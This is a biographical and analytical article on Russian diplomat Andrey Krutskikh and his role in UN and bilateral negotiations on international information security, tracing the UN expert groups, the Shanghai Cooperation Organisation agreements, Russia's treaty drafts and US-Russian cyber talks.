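# Andrey Krutskikh: Soviet and Russian diplomat and information security envoy

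## Education, early postings and the field he came to lead

Andrey Vladimirovich Krutskikh (born 1951) is a retired Russian diplomat who became his country's chief negotiator on information security. He entered the Soviet Foreign Ministry in 1973 and later chaired a United Nations expert group on information security. He became the ministry's coordinator for the subject in 2012 and the Russian President's special representative in 2014, and he ran the ministry's information security department from 13 January 2020. Governments have argued at the UN since 1998 about what states may do to one another through computer networks, and Krutskikh represented Russia in those debates for much of that time.

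Most of the public detail about Krutskikh's earlier life comes from one short official biography. The National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS), a Russian expert body that dates from 2018, published it when the ministry made him head of department. The association is not neutral. In *International Information Security*, an interview with a Russian academic journal, Krutskikh (2022) said that a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council headed its supervisory board. He now sits on its presidium. There is no particular reason to doubt the biography's bare facts, but it contains few of them.

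### Training and postings

Krutskikh graduated in 1973 from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the Foreign Ministry's university, and joined the ministry the same year. He speaks English and Spanish. OpenSanctions, a database of people under sanctions, lists Moscow as his birthplace, but that detail is less reliable than the rest because the database supplements its entry with data from Wikidata, which anyone can edit.

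For the decades after 1973, the biography only lists his posts. In Moscow he worked in the Department of North America, the Department of Security and Disarmament and the Department for New Challenges and Threats. Abroad he served in the embassies in Washington and Ottawa and in the consulate general in Montreal. The list gives no dates or job titles and may not be in chronological order, so he could have been in Washington as a junior attaché under Brezhnev or as a senior counsellor under Yeltsin. It does show a regional speciality, since four of the six entries concern the United States and Canada. He also speaks Spanish, but no entry concerns a Spanish-speaking country.

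The institution names in Krutskikh's biography are too weak a clue to date his postings, because official biographies often put modern names on old institutions. This one never uses the word "Soviet", even for the ministry that he joined in 1973. It calls the missions embassies "of the Russian Federation", which, taken literally, would put them after the Soviet Union's collapse in December 1991. It also calls the disarmament department "Security and Disarmament Affairs", so perhaps Krutskikh arrived there in the 1990s or after. An IAEA biography of Grigory Berdennikov, another diplomat who left MGIMO in 1973, uses that name for the department that he directed in 1998–1999, but "Arms Limitation and Disarmament" for the one where he worked from 1986 to 1992.

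Berdennikov's biography is also more detailed than Krutskikh's, covering his career almost year by year, from the Soviet mission in New York (1973–1978) to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (1993–1998). *Andrei Kelin*, a profile from the Russian International Affairs Council, lists Kelin, who joined the ministry in 1979 and later became ambassador in London, as an expert on the Soviet delegation to the INF and START negotiations, the two major missile talks of the 1980s. Krutskikh's biography names no delegation, negotiation or treaty. He may have taken part in such talks while working in a disarmament department, but the biography is not enough evidence to call him a veteran of the missile negotiations.

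Krutskikh is a Doctor of History, the higher of two research degrees in the Russian system; the lower one, the candidate's degree, is closer to a Western PhD. He held the doctorate by January 2020, but the biography does not give the year he received it, the subject of the dissertation or the institution. It credits him with "numerous" research and journalistic works on the history of international relations but names none of them, so it does not show what he first published or when. He is also a professor and a full member of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences, a public organisation separate from the state's much older Russian Academy of Sciences.

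His state awards, respectable for a senior official, are the Order of Friendship, both classes of the medal of the Order For Services to the Fatherland, and a letter of gratitude from the President. They too are undated, so it is impossible to say whether he received them for his work on information security or for something earlier.

### What work on disarmament teaches

The disarmament department is the most relevant entry on the list to his later career, because Russia has partly used the tools of arms control to deal with computer networks. Those tools developed through the missile agreements between Moscow and Washington, the first of which was signed in 1972, the year before Krutskikh joined the ministry.

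An arms control treaty is legally binding and sets out what each party gives up and how it may withdraw. The great powers have also insisted on parity, with neither side accepting a lower ceiling than the other. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Because the two arsenals were made up differently, the effect of these limits depended heavily on counting rules, such as how many warheads to attribute to a bomber that could carry varying loads. Each side also wanted to verify the other's compliance. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, each country sent inspectors to the other's bases and kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

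Much of this vocabulary reappears in the Russian Federation's *Basic Principles for State Policy in the Field of International Information Security to 2020*, a government planning document. It calls for confidence-building measures, a convention for UN member states to adopt, and a legal regime of "non-proliferation of information weapons". It treats hostile uses of technology as threats to "strategic stability", the Cold War term for a balance in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first. It also refers to parity, but here the word means a technological level that Russia intends to reach on its own, by making more use of information technology in its economy, rather than a ceiling that both sides negotiate, as in a missile treaty.

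Little of the verification used in arms control carries over to the document. It proposes no inspections of information weapons. The nearest thing is a mechanism for continuous international monitoring against "extremist" uses of technology, including interference in other states' affairs, which would cover what people do on the networks rather than what governments have in their arsenals. Inspections would be impractical because, unlike missile silos, which an inspector can count, a malicious program can be copied in seconds and hidden on a memory stick. It also often depends on a software flaw that the intended victim has not noticed, so showing it to the other side's inspectors would reveal the flaw and make the program useless.

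The evidence does not show that this approach came from Krutskikh's own past. According to the Russian Federation's document, working bodies of the Security Council prepare the proposals for carrying out the policy, and the Foreign Ministry coordinates the agencies involved. A generation of Soviet diplomats and officers shared the concepts of arms control. Krutskikh's training would have made the approach familiar to him, whoever thought of it first.

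### "International information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russia calls the field "international information security", a term that covers more than "cybersecurity". The Russian Federation defines it as a condition of the global information space in which there is no destructive and unlawful interference with critical information infrastructure, and no violation of the rights of the individual, society and the state "in the information sphere". Western security engineers would recognise the first part. The second gives society and the state rights of their own, which words or images can violate without any interference with infrastructure.

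The threats that follow from the definition fall under four headings:

- the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, in UN documents) as an "information weapon" for hostile military and political purposes;
- terrorist uses, from attacks on infrastructure to propaganda and recruitment;
- interference in the internal affairs of states, together with disturbing public order and inciting ethnic or religious hatred;
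- crime, such as breaking into computers and spreading malicious software.

"Cybersecurity", the usual Western term, covers the crimes against computers and the parts of the first two headings that involve attacks on computers, networks or data. It means keeping systems running and preventing anyone from reading or altering data without permission. It excludes most of the third heading.

Suppose a broadcaster in a neighbouring country runs a series of articles on its website in the weeks before an election. The articles accuse the ruling party of theft and urge citizens to protest. Nobody steals a password and no server fails. Under the Russian term the articles are a threat because they are foreign interference in internal affairs, but under the Western term they normally are not, since no computer is harmed. The Russian term applies even if the accusations are true, because its list of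 threats has no exception for accurate reporting. If the broadcaster had instead published emails that hackers stole from the ruling party, a cybersecurity specialist would object to the theft, while the Russian term would cover the publication too.

A treaty built on the wider term would therefore affect what people may publish across borders, and the obvious objection is that governments could use it as a legal pretext for suppressing criticism. In its favor, non-intervention is an old principle of international law, and a successful campaign of political manipulation may harm a country more than a week of server failures. The Russian Federation's document lists both non-interference and respect for human rights among the principles of the system it proposes, but it has no rule for the disputed cases, where the two conflict.

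English-language reports often blur the difference between cybersecurity and the broader Russian concept of information security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia government appoints Krutskikh as cybersecurity coordinator* used the Western term, although his brief covered the Russian concept. The Russian state agency TASS also used the Western term, both in the headline *Russian-US dialogue on cybersecurity practically ceased to exist* and in its English rendering of Krutskikh's words.

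### The UN forums and the diplomatic titles

Two UN forums recur throughout his career. One is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which brought together specialists from 15 to 25 states who, according to Krutskikh, took part in a personal capacity. He chaired the first two of its several rounds (2004–2005 and 2009–2010). The group worked by consensus, so a single member could block a report. It agreed reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2015 report recommended 11 voluntary, non-binding norms for how states should use ICTs.

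The Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which Russia proposed in 2018, dealt with the same subject but was open to all UN member states on equal terms. The first group finished with a consensus report in March 2021, and the General Assembly mandated a second for 2021–2025. Another body, the Global Mechanism, has since followed, and NAIIS (2026) reported applying for accreditation there in April 2026.

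Krutskikh holds the rank of Ambassador Extraordinary and Plenipotentiary. In Russia this is a personal rank, rather like a general's, and its holder need not lead an embassy. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Grushko Alexander Viktorovich*, for instance, records that Grushko, a deputy minister, received it in July 2004. Krutskikh's biography mentions service in two embassies but does not say that he led one. NAIIS's *Members of Presidium*, on the association's website, now adds "retired" after his rank.

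An ambassador-at-large, by contrast, has a job, not just a rank. He works for the Foreign Ministry on a subject or set of negotiations instead of representing Russia in one host country. A typical case is Marat Berdyev, an ambassador-at-large since March 2023, who handles the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC (PIR Center, *Marat Berdyev*).

A special representative speaks and negotiates for the President on one subject. The President assigns the role by decree, usually to someone who already holds another post. Vladimir Putin's decree choosing Krutskikh's successor assigned the "duties" of special representative to Artur Lyukmanov, director of the Foreign Ministry's information security department, according to Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry's Int'l Info Security Dept head Lyukmanov appointed presidential envoy*. Igor Levitin, an adviser to the President, received a similar role for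 international sports cooperation in 2024. Krutskikh was also ambassador-at-large, a ministry post, while he was special representative, according to the Ukrainian sanctions listing in OpenSanctions.

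## Negotiating rules at the United Nations

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it that December, without a vote, as resolution 53/70. The resolution invited governments to submit their views on the threats and on whether the world needed new principles to deal with them.

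The evidence does not show that Krutskikh helped to write the draft. In *Parabasis Cyber diplomacy in Stalemate*, Tikk and Kerttunen (2023) trace the idea to the Kremlin but name no drafter. They suggest that Moscow wanted to offset the US lead in military technology shown in the First Gulf War, and to keep control of information at home after its experience in Chechnya. Krutskikh does not claim authorship in his 2022 interview, saying only that "our country" submitted the draft. He adds that the vast majority of UN members supported it, although there was no vote to confirm this.

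In these years Russia sought a legal regime banning "information weapons", and its 1999 submission listed the mass manipulation of another state's population among the threats. Belarus, Mexico and Brazil favoured the idea of arms control in this field. The United States called general principles premature, and Britain replied that the law of armed conflict already covered the use of such technologies. Both also saw a threat to the free flow of information. The European Union doubted that a disarmament committee was the right place to discuss most of the subject.

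### The two groups he chaired

In 2003 the Assembly asked for a study by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Six rounds followed:

| Round | States | Chair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | Andrey Krutskikh, Russia | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Andrey Krutskikh, Russia | Consensus report |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Deborah Stokes, Australia | Consensus report |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Carlos Perez, Brazil | Consensus report |
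| 2016–2017 | 25 | Karsten Geier, Germany | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Guilherme Patriota, Brazil | Consensus report |

The members of the first group unanimously elected Krutskikh in July 2004, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005). Its membership list has him as deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's disarmament and security department, a post that his official biography leaves undated. By 2010 he was deputy director of the Department of New Challenges and Threats, so he was already negotiating on information security in both jobs.

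The first group met for a total of four weeks and could not agree on a report. The Secretary-General blamed the complexity of the issues, but Tikk and Kerttunen quote the chair as saying that, even with translation, the members "spoke different languages with respect to essential issues", because they had no agreed definitions and read international law differently. According to a fact sheet from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the experts also considered whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. The same disagreement separates "international information security" from "cybersecurity".

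A chairman can steer the drafting and keep people talking, but he cannot override a veto. The failure in 2005 is therefore weak evidence against Krutskikh's skill as a negotiator. The success in 2010 is only slightly better evidence of his skill, because a good deal had changed by then. Politically motivated cyberattacks had hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The United States had cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution on the subject from 2005 to 2008, but its new administration was more willing to talk.

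Krutskikh signed the letter that sent the second group's report to the Secretary-General in July 2010. In that report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010), the experts made five recommendations:

- further talks on norms for how states use ICTs;
- confidence-building measures, including an exchange of views on the use of ICTs in conflict;
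- an exchange of information on national laws and strategies;
- help for less developed countries;
- a search for common terms and definitions, which the 2005 group had lacked.

None of this was binding. Perhaps the most durable line in the report was that, because ICTs are unusual, "additional norms could be developed over time". The next two groups repeated it word for word. It suited Russia, which could treat it as an opening for a treaty, and the United States conceded nothing by accepting it, since a norm need not be a legal obligation.

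### The Shanghai group and the two Russian drafts

Krutskikh also chaired an expert group on the subject at a security body, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). The profile printed with his 2022 interview mentions the role without dates. *Political and Legal Framework of the International Information Security System* (Boyko, 2022) traces the group to a June 2006 decision by the leaders of the SCO, whose members were then Russia, China and four Central Asian states. Sergey Boyko works for the office of Russia's Security Council, so he is describing his own side's policy.

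After three years the group produced an intergovernmental agreement, which the members signed in Yekaterinburg on 16 June 2009. Boyko calls it the world's first multilateral agreement in the field. The parties agreed to respond jointly to threats and to work on international law limiting the spread and use of information weapons. Unlike the UN reports, the agreement was binding, but its six parties already shared the main position, that harmful information was itself a security threat. Boyko credits SCO cooperation with a significant fall in attacks on members' critical infrastructure but gives no figures.

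The same countries then took their ideas to the UN. On 12 September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan circulated a draft international code of conduct for information security, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan later joined. States that chose to adhere would promise not to use ICTs for hostile acts and to help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined another country's political and social stability. The last clause could easily cover a newspaper's criticism of a government. The six states submitted a revised code in January 2015.

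Later that September, at a meeting of senior security officials in Yekaterinburg, Russia presented a concept for a convention on international information security, a binding treaty that would be open to all UN members. It recognised everyone's right to seek, receive and impart information, but allowed states to limit that right by law to protect national and public security. Russia's 2021 version narrowed the exception, requiring restrictions to be necessary for listed purposes such as national security, public order or the rights of others. This wording closely follows the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most Western states have ratified, so the objection to the clause is weaker than it was in 2011. Critics can still reasonably ask how governments that treat foreign criticism as interference would apply it.

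Some accounts credit Krutskikh with helping to draft both texts. This is plausible because he was a senior official who chaired the SCO's experts, but neither Boyko's history nor Krutskikh's interview names a drafter.

In the interview Krutskikh also says that 52 states were "co-authors" of the convention in 2011, citing a report in the newspaper Kommersant from that September. This is hard to believe. Boyko, who had strong reason to advertise such support, describes the concept as Russia's and mentions no co-authors. The milder, voluntary code had only four sponsors ten days earlier. Krutskikh's number may be a count of the countries that attended the presentation in Yekaterinburg, rather than of those that helped write the text.

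### What the experts agreed in 2013 and 2015

Krutskikh was Russia's expert in the next two rounds but did not chair them. Michele Markoff of the State Department was the American expert in the first four rounds, so the two worked on the same problem for more than a decade.

The 2013 group agreed that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applied to the use of ICTs, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013). Tikk and Kerttunen treat this as a concession by Russia, which had wanted a new legal instrument but accepted the American and British view that existing law was enough to keep the peace. In return, the experts agreed that state sovereignty applied to conduct in this field and to the infrastructure on a state's territory, and they took note of the code of conduct.

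The experts named the Charter in their text, which governs when states may use force, but not humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which governs how states may fight once a war has begun. They left the question of how the law applied for further study. The magazine Arms Control Today nevertheless reported that the group had found the law of armed conflict applicable too.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015) went further, setting out the 11 voluntary norms, several of them specific. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should encourage people to report software flaws and respect human rights online,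 including freedom of expression. The norms do not include the content restrictions that the code of conduct would have introduced.

The legal section is more evasive. The experts noted the "inherent right of States to take measures" that the Charter recognises, plainly meaning self-defence but not naming it. They listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without mentioning humanitarian law, from which they come. They also agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country might not be enough to blame its government. Russia valued this point, and its delegate repeated it in the First Committee that year. The American delegate, according to the United Nations summary of the debate, preferred existing law supplemented by voluntary norms.

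Russia did not treat the outcome as a defeat. It introduced that autumn's United Nations draft resolution, which welcomed both the application of existing law and the voluntary norms.

### The deadlock of 2017

Expectations for the next round were high, and at least 60 countries competed for the 20 seats not reserved for permanent members of the Security Council. The experts were to study how international law applied. According to the United Nations report on the round, they were still considering drafts on topics ranging from threats to capacity-building on the last day of their final meeting, and they reached no consensus.

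Three parts of international law caused most of the difficulty. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense against an armed attack. The law of countermeasures allows a state that has suffered a lesser wrong to take otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make the offender stop. Humanitarian law protects civilians in armed conflict. If malicious software shut down a country's power grid and people died, a lawyer would have to ask whether this was an armed attack, how the victim could respond, and which targets were off limits.

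In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, Markoff (2017) said she had sought clear statements on all three. She argued that without them, states could not predict how others would respond to an incident and would not know that the law limited their own response. Without naming any country, she concluded that those who refused believed themselves "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends".

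According to Tikk and Kerttunen, Russia and China instead read the Charter's ban on force as absolute where ICTs were concerned, and China argued that any mention of self-defence or humanitarian law would make cyber conflict look legitimate. In his 2022 interview, Krutskikh made much the same objection to the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law by experts whom a NATO-accredited centre had invited. He accused the experts of "essentially legitimizing the use of ICTs for military purposes".

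Markoff had the stronger legal case. Rules on the treatment of prisoners do not encourage anyone to take prisoners, and the 2015 group, which included Krutskikh, had already agreed that the Charter applied "in its entirety", including Article 51. But her conclusion about motives does not follow. A government can oppose a text on self-defence because it fears that a stronger country will use it to justify retaliation on weak evidence. That fear is not absurd when attribution is difficult and, as Tikk and Kerttunen point out, the states pressing hardest for the text had their own operational interests in cyberspace.

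### Two forums, then one

Russia responded to the deadlock by proposing a larger forum, the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG). The Assembly approved it on 5 December 2018, in resolution 73/27, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions. Later that month it approved an American resolution for another 25-member expert group, by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions. At least 64 states must have voted for both resolutions. Many governments evidently cared more about continuing the talks than about picking a side.

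Krutskikh presents the working group as a response to international demand and as the first "truly democratic" forum on the subject. The competition for seats in 2016 had shown that the demand was real. Russia also gained from the change, since many developing countries share its attachment to sovereignty and its distrust of Western technology. The resolution listed 13 rules, norms and principles. Boyko traces them partly to the SCO's code of conduct, which helps explain why Western governments voted against the resolution.

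On 31 December 2020, before the working group had finished, the Assembly adopted a Russian resolution creating a second group for 2021–2025. Krutskikh later said an "impressive majority" of states had supported the proposal. The vote was 92 to 50, with 21 abstentions. The votes in favour came from fewer than half of the UN's 193 members and were 27 fewer than in 2018.

Both forums nevertheless succeeded. The working group adopted its report by consensus in March 2021, reaffirming the earlier agreements on law and norms with the whole UN membership present. The expert group followed in May, and the Russian Foreign Ministry praised its report as the result of pragmatic talks "without politicisation". The experts agreed on wording that each side could accept on humanitarian law, the issue that had caused the 2017 round to fail. They noted that this law applied only in armed conflict and that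 recalling its principles in no way legitimised or encouraged conflict.

In the autumn of 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored resolution 76/19, which welcomed both reports and backed the new working group. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December, ending three years of rival resolutions. The two countries had agreed on where to negotiate, but they remained as far apart as before on a treaty. Krutskikh does not mention the resolution in his interview of May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he was accusing the West of waging cyber war.

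### A treaty or voluntary norms

Krutskikh argues that norms "voluntary and recommendatory in nature" are not enough to keep the peace, so states need a treaty with legally binding rules. A government that ignores a voluntary norm may embarrass itself, but the norm alone gives the victim no legal claim.

Western governments reply that binding rules already exist. A state that cripples a foreign hospital's computers may well have violated the UN Charter or the rule against intervention, whether or not a treaty mentions computers. These governments see the voluntary norms as a supplement to the law that is quicker to agree on and easier to revise than a treaty. Boyko quotes the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who called norms a "flexible middle ground" between rigid treaties and doing nothing. Western governments also fear that a treaty would restrict free speech, and the Russian drafts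 give them grounds to.

Even with a treaty, the victim of a violation would have to prove which state was responsible. It would then rely on the law of state responsibility, including countermeasures, which Markoff had failed to get into the 2017 text. It is therefore difficult to demand enforceable rules while resisting discussion of what a victim may do when a state breaks them.

Western governments disagree about what existing law requires, which weakens their claim that it is sufficient. According to Tikk and Kerttunen, Britain has argued that sovereignty is a principle, not a rule that a cyber operation can break. Germany accepts a binding duty of "due diligence" to stop harmful activity from its own territory, but the United States and Britain do not. A clear rule on sovereignty would hinder espionage and low-level operations by the major cyberpowers, so some of the vagueness is convenient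 for them.

Russia has obtained one binding text, a convention on cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on Russia's proposal for the convention, and adopted the finished text in December 2024. The treaty mainly covers cooperation between police and prosecutors and does not regulate what states' militaries and intelligence services do to one another.

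### The permanent body

The second working group finished in July 2025. By then others were speaking for Russia. In *Выступление заместителя руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a speech to the First Committee that October, Vorontsov (2025) counted four consensus reports in five years. He also claimed that Russia had the idea for the group's most practical result, a global directory of contacts through which governments can exchange information about computer attacks.

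The group's last major decision was to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, so talks no longer depend on the Assembly renewing a temporary group every few years. Vorontsov welcomed this and said Russia would use the new body to discuss legally binding agreements, which he described as part of its mandate. He was equally pleased that it would make all decisions by consensus, on procedure as well as substance. That rule protects Russia from being outvoted, but it also means a treaty would need the consent of the governments that have resisted one since 1999.

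## Presidential envoy and head of a Foreign Ministry department

While Krutskikh chaired the UN experts, information security was a secondary task of departments that mainly handled other matters, and he remained responsible for it as he moved between them. Between 2012 and 2020, it gained a permanent post and its own department.

### Coordinator and envoy

The date when Krutskikh became coordinator is less certain than the dates of his other appointments. Infosecurity Magazine took the news from the Russian agency RIA Novosti and cited no order or decree. Its report is undated but says the UN expert group would resume work in a few months. The next group first met in August 2012, so the ministry probably chose Krutskikh in the first half of that year. RIA Novosti interpreted the choice as a sign that Moscow had realised it needed people to match the Americans. This is reasonable, since the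 US State Department had had its own coordinator for cyber issues since 2011.

A statement on a later US-Russian meeting, archived by The American Presidency Project, gives his title as "Special Coordinator for Political Affairs in the Use of ICTs". The word "Political" is probably important because Krutskikh negotiated with other governments about the technology, while the security services were responsible for protecting Russia's own networks.

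Krutskikh became the President's special representative for international cooperation in information security in 2014, according to the profile printed with his 2022 interview. The profile gives no day, month or decree number. The official NAIIS biography omits both this post and that of coordinator, although he was still the President's envoy when the association published it. His duties are therefore known only from the title. The post raised his standing, because he now spoke for the President as well as the ministry.

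### The forty-second department

At the end of 2018 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, announced that the Foreign Ministry would get an information security division. The ministry's statute left no obvious room for one. A decree that November had set the number of departments at 41 from 2019, according to Interfax's *Russian foreign minister to have 10 rather than 11 deputies starting 2019*.

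A year later, Putin raised the limit to 42 by a decree that took effect on 27 December 2019. The ministry's central staff grew from 3,358 to 3,391, according to E Hacking News' *The Russian President created a new Department for information security* (2019). The 33 extra posts roughly indicate the size of the new department, though some may have gone elsewhere. The blog also reports an annual payroll of 3.5 billion roubles, which it wrongly converts to $57,000 instead of about $57 million. This payroll must cover the whole central office, since it works out at about a million roubles for each of the 3,391 staff.

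The department's main task is to draft and carry out state policy on international information security, including measures against military, terrorist and criminal uses of information technology. According to TASS's *Russian Foreign Ministry's new department to handle international information security*, it also oversees Russia's work in international organisations, deals with the legal side of internet use and proposes improvements to the legal basis for cooperation with other states. Ednews' *Russian Foreign Ministry creates new department on international cybersecurity affairs* also mentions bilateral relations.

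Cyber Policy Portal's *Department of International Information Security of the Russian Federation* also lists internet governance and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Universal Postal Union, among the department's responsibilities. The postal work looks like an administrative leftover. The ITU matters a good deal to Russia, which wants it to take over the management of internet names and numbers from ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that, in Krutskikh's view, the US government controls.

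The ministry probably needed a department by then because there was too much work for one envoy. Russia was negotiating in two UN forums on state behaviour at once, and on the day the decree came into force, the General Assembly voted to start work on a cybercrime convention.

The ministry appointed Krutskikh director by its own order, and NAIIS dates his term from 13 January 2020. He remained special representative, so he now held one post from the President and another from the minister. The English heading of his 2022 interview gives his title as "Acting Director", which is almost certainly a translator's mistake. The Russian heading and the abstracts in both languages have "director", and the 2020 order had given him the full post.

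### The Security Council's share

The department shared this work with Russia's Security Council. The President chairs the Council, which brings together the heads of the main security and foreign policy bodies and has a permanent staff. The Basic Principles that Putin approved on 24 July 2013 had already given the Council's working bodies a part in the policy, and in March 2021 he took a draft replacement for that document to a Council meeting.

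In practice, the Foreign Ministry led at the UN, while the staff of Russia's Security Council handled the more sensitive contacts with Washington. This division of work predated Krutskikh's department. A secure telephone line for crises, one of the US-Russian measures of 2013, connected the White House cybersecurity coordinator to a deputy secretary of the Security Council, not to Krutskikh.

### The 2013 agreements

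On 17 June 2013 Barack Obama and Putin announced a set of confidence-building measures and a working group to follow up on them. In *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, they said the group should be set up within a month and start practical work immediately. ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, listed three measures: the telephone line, exchanges of technical information between national computer emergency response teams, and use of the nuclear risk reduction centres to send questions between governments.

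Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up these centres in 1987 to exchange notices about missiles and avoid an accidental war. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, and both are staffed around the clock. Under the new arrangement, if an American electricity company found malicious software that seemed to come from a Russian server, Washington could send a formal inquiry through its centre. The duty officers in Moscow would pass it to the responsible agency and return the answer. The arrangement was meant to reduce "the possibility of misperception and escalation", according to the White House description kept by The American Presidency Project.

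Krutskikh was one of two co-coordinators at a meeting of the working group, which discussed how to put the measures into effect. He was still called coordinator then, so the meeting probably took place in late 2013 or early 2014. It is less certain that he also negotiated the measures, although he had been the ministry's coordinator for about a year when the presidents announced them.

The 2016 American election seriously tested the channels. In *Deputy Foreign Minister Oleg Syromolotov's interview with Rossiya Segodnya International Information Agency* (2020), published by the Russian Foreign Ministry, Syromolotov said that the two sides had used them "very successfully" and that Russia had answered American requests in detail. He added that Moscow offered in 2017 to publish the correspondence, but Washington refused because it was sensitive. Although the channels carried questions and replies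 as intended, they did not make either government believe the other. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies concluded that Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election.

### Putin's offer of September 2020

By the spring of 2020 the working group was no longer meeting. Syromolotov complained that Washington "invariably fails to respond" to attempts to revive cooperation, and said that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov had raised the group again in a call with US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. This account comes only from the Russian side.

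Putin then made the offer himself, on 25 September 2020. The programme in Putin (2020), *Statement by H.E. Mr Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*, had four points:

- to restore a regular high-level dialogue between the two countries' agencies;
- to keep communication open through the nuclear risk reduction centres, the computer emergency teams and senior security officials;
- to conclude an agreement on preventing incidents in the information space;
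- to exchange guarantees against interfering in each other's internal affairs, including elections.

He also proposed a worldwide political commitment by states not to strike first with ICTs.

The first two points would mostly have restored what Obama and Putin had agreed in 2013. The third was newer and was modelled on the Soviet-American agreement of 25 May 1972 on incidents at sea. The two navies had been shadowing each other closely enough to risk collisions. They agreed that their ships would keep a safe distance, not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and warn of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, so neither side had to give up any weapons.

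That makes it a more promising model for computer networks than a missile treaty, because it needs no inspectors to count anything. But a captain in 1972 could usually see which ship had come too close and what flag it flew. A company that finds an intruder in its network may need months to work out who sent him, and the government it blames can deny involvement. Rules of this kind would help much more with accidents and misunderstandings than with deliberate harm.

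The fourth point was harder for Washington to accept. An exchange of guarantees implies that either party might interfere, and the wording covered interference by any means, with ICTs as one example. Russia views interference broadly, so Moscow might have accused the United States of breaking its promise by funding a critical broadcaster. The timing, less than six weeks before a presidential election, also made acceptance harder.

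Krutskikh says that the offer received "no substantive response". This is true only in the sense that Washington did not negotiate on the four points. It did respond publicly. On 19 October 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of destructive cyberattacks, and John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, dismissed the offer as propaganda. Krutskikh does not claim to have drafted the four points.

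### From Geneva to the break

Joe Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 (not in July, as Krutskikh's interview has it) and agreed to expert talks. A criminal group that American officials said was based in Russia had just forced a major US fuel pipeline to shut down, so Biden was mainly interested in ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. He also gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he considered off limits to attack.

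The office of the Russian Security Council and the American National Security Council ran the talks, in what Krutskikh calls a "Kremlin — White House" format. His department had existed for a year and a half by then and was formally responsible for bilateral relations, but he does not say that he or his staff took part. He reports, without giving figures, that the two sides exchanged operational information on cybercrime, that prosecutors cooperated more closely, and that the national centres for computer incidents sent each other more and better data. At least one result was visible in January 2022, when Russia's security service announced that it had detained members of the ransomware gang REvil after an American request.

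The talks ended after Russia invaded Ukraine, though Krutskikh's account of the break does not mention the invasion. He says the White House "unilaterally withdrew" from the channel in the spring of 2022, refused to continue discussing the security of critical infrastructure and ended joint work against cybercriminals. He says it also rejected a Russian proposal to "deanonymize the Internet", a far larger undertaking than exchanging data on hackers.

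It is plausible that Washington ended the contacts, and Krutskikh's interviewer assumed it in his question. The dispute is over who was to blame. In February 2022 the White House had publicly accused Russian military intelligence of attacks that knocked Ukrainian banks and government sites offline. On 10 May the United States and its allies blamed Russia for disabling thousands of satellite modems about an hour before its troops crossed the border. These accusations are not a formal explanation for closing the channel, but they show the American side of the dispute. Washington believed that Russia was using cyberattacks to support an invasion, so talks with it about protecting power stations must have seemed rather pointless.

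Krutskikh was still envoy that October, when he told the journal International Affairs that Washington did "not currently need talks". TASS quoted him as saying that Washington had "almost completely suspended" the dialogue. This was slightly weaker than his claim in May that all joint work against cybercriminals had stopped, so some contact may have remained. He also accused the Americans of trying to keep Russian negotiators out of UN headquarters in New York.

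### Succession, sanctions and retirement

On 25 July, probably in 2023, Putin issued a decree giving the special representative's duties to Artur Lyukmanov. Interfax's report of the decree omits the year, but it cannot be earlier than 2023 because Krutskikh was still envoy in October 2022. Lyukmanov was already director of the department, so Krutskikh must have left that job first, sometime after the May 2022 interview, when he still held it.

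Interfax gives no reason for the change and says of Krutskikh only that he "previously held the position". He would have been in his early seventies, so retirement is the simplest explanation, and nothing in the report suggests that he fell out of favour. The decree also kept the two posts together. Krutskikh had been envoy for about six years before he became head of the department, whereas Lyukmanov was already its director when he received the envoy's duties.

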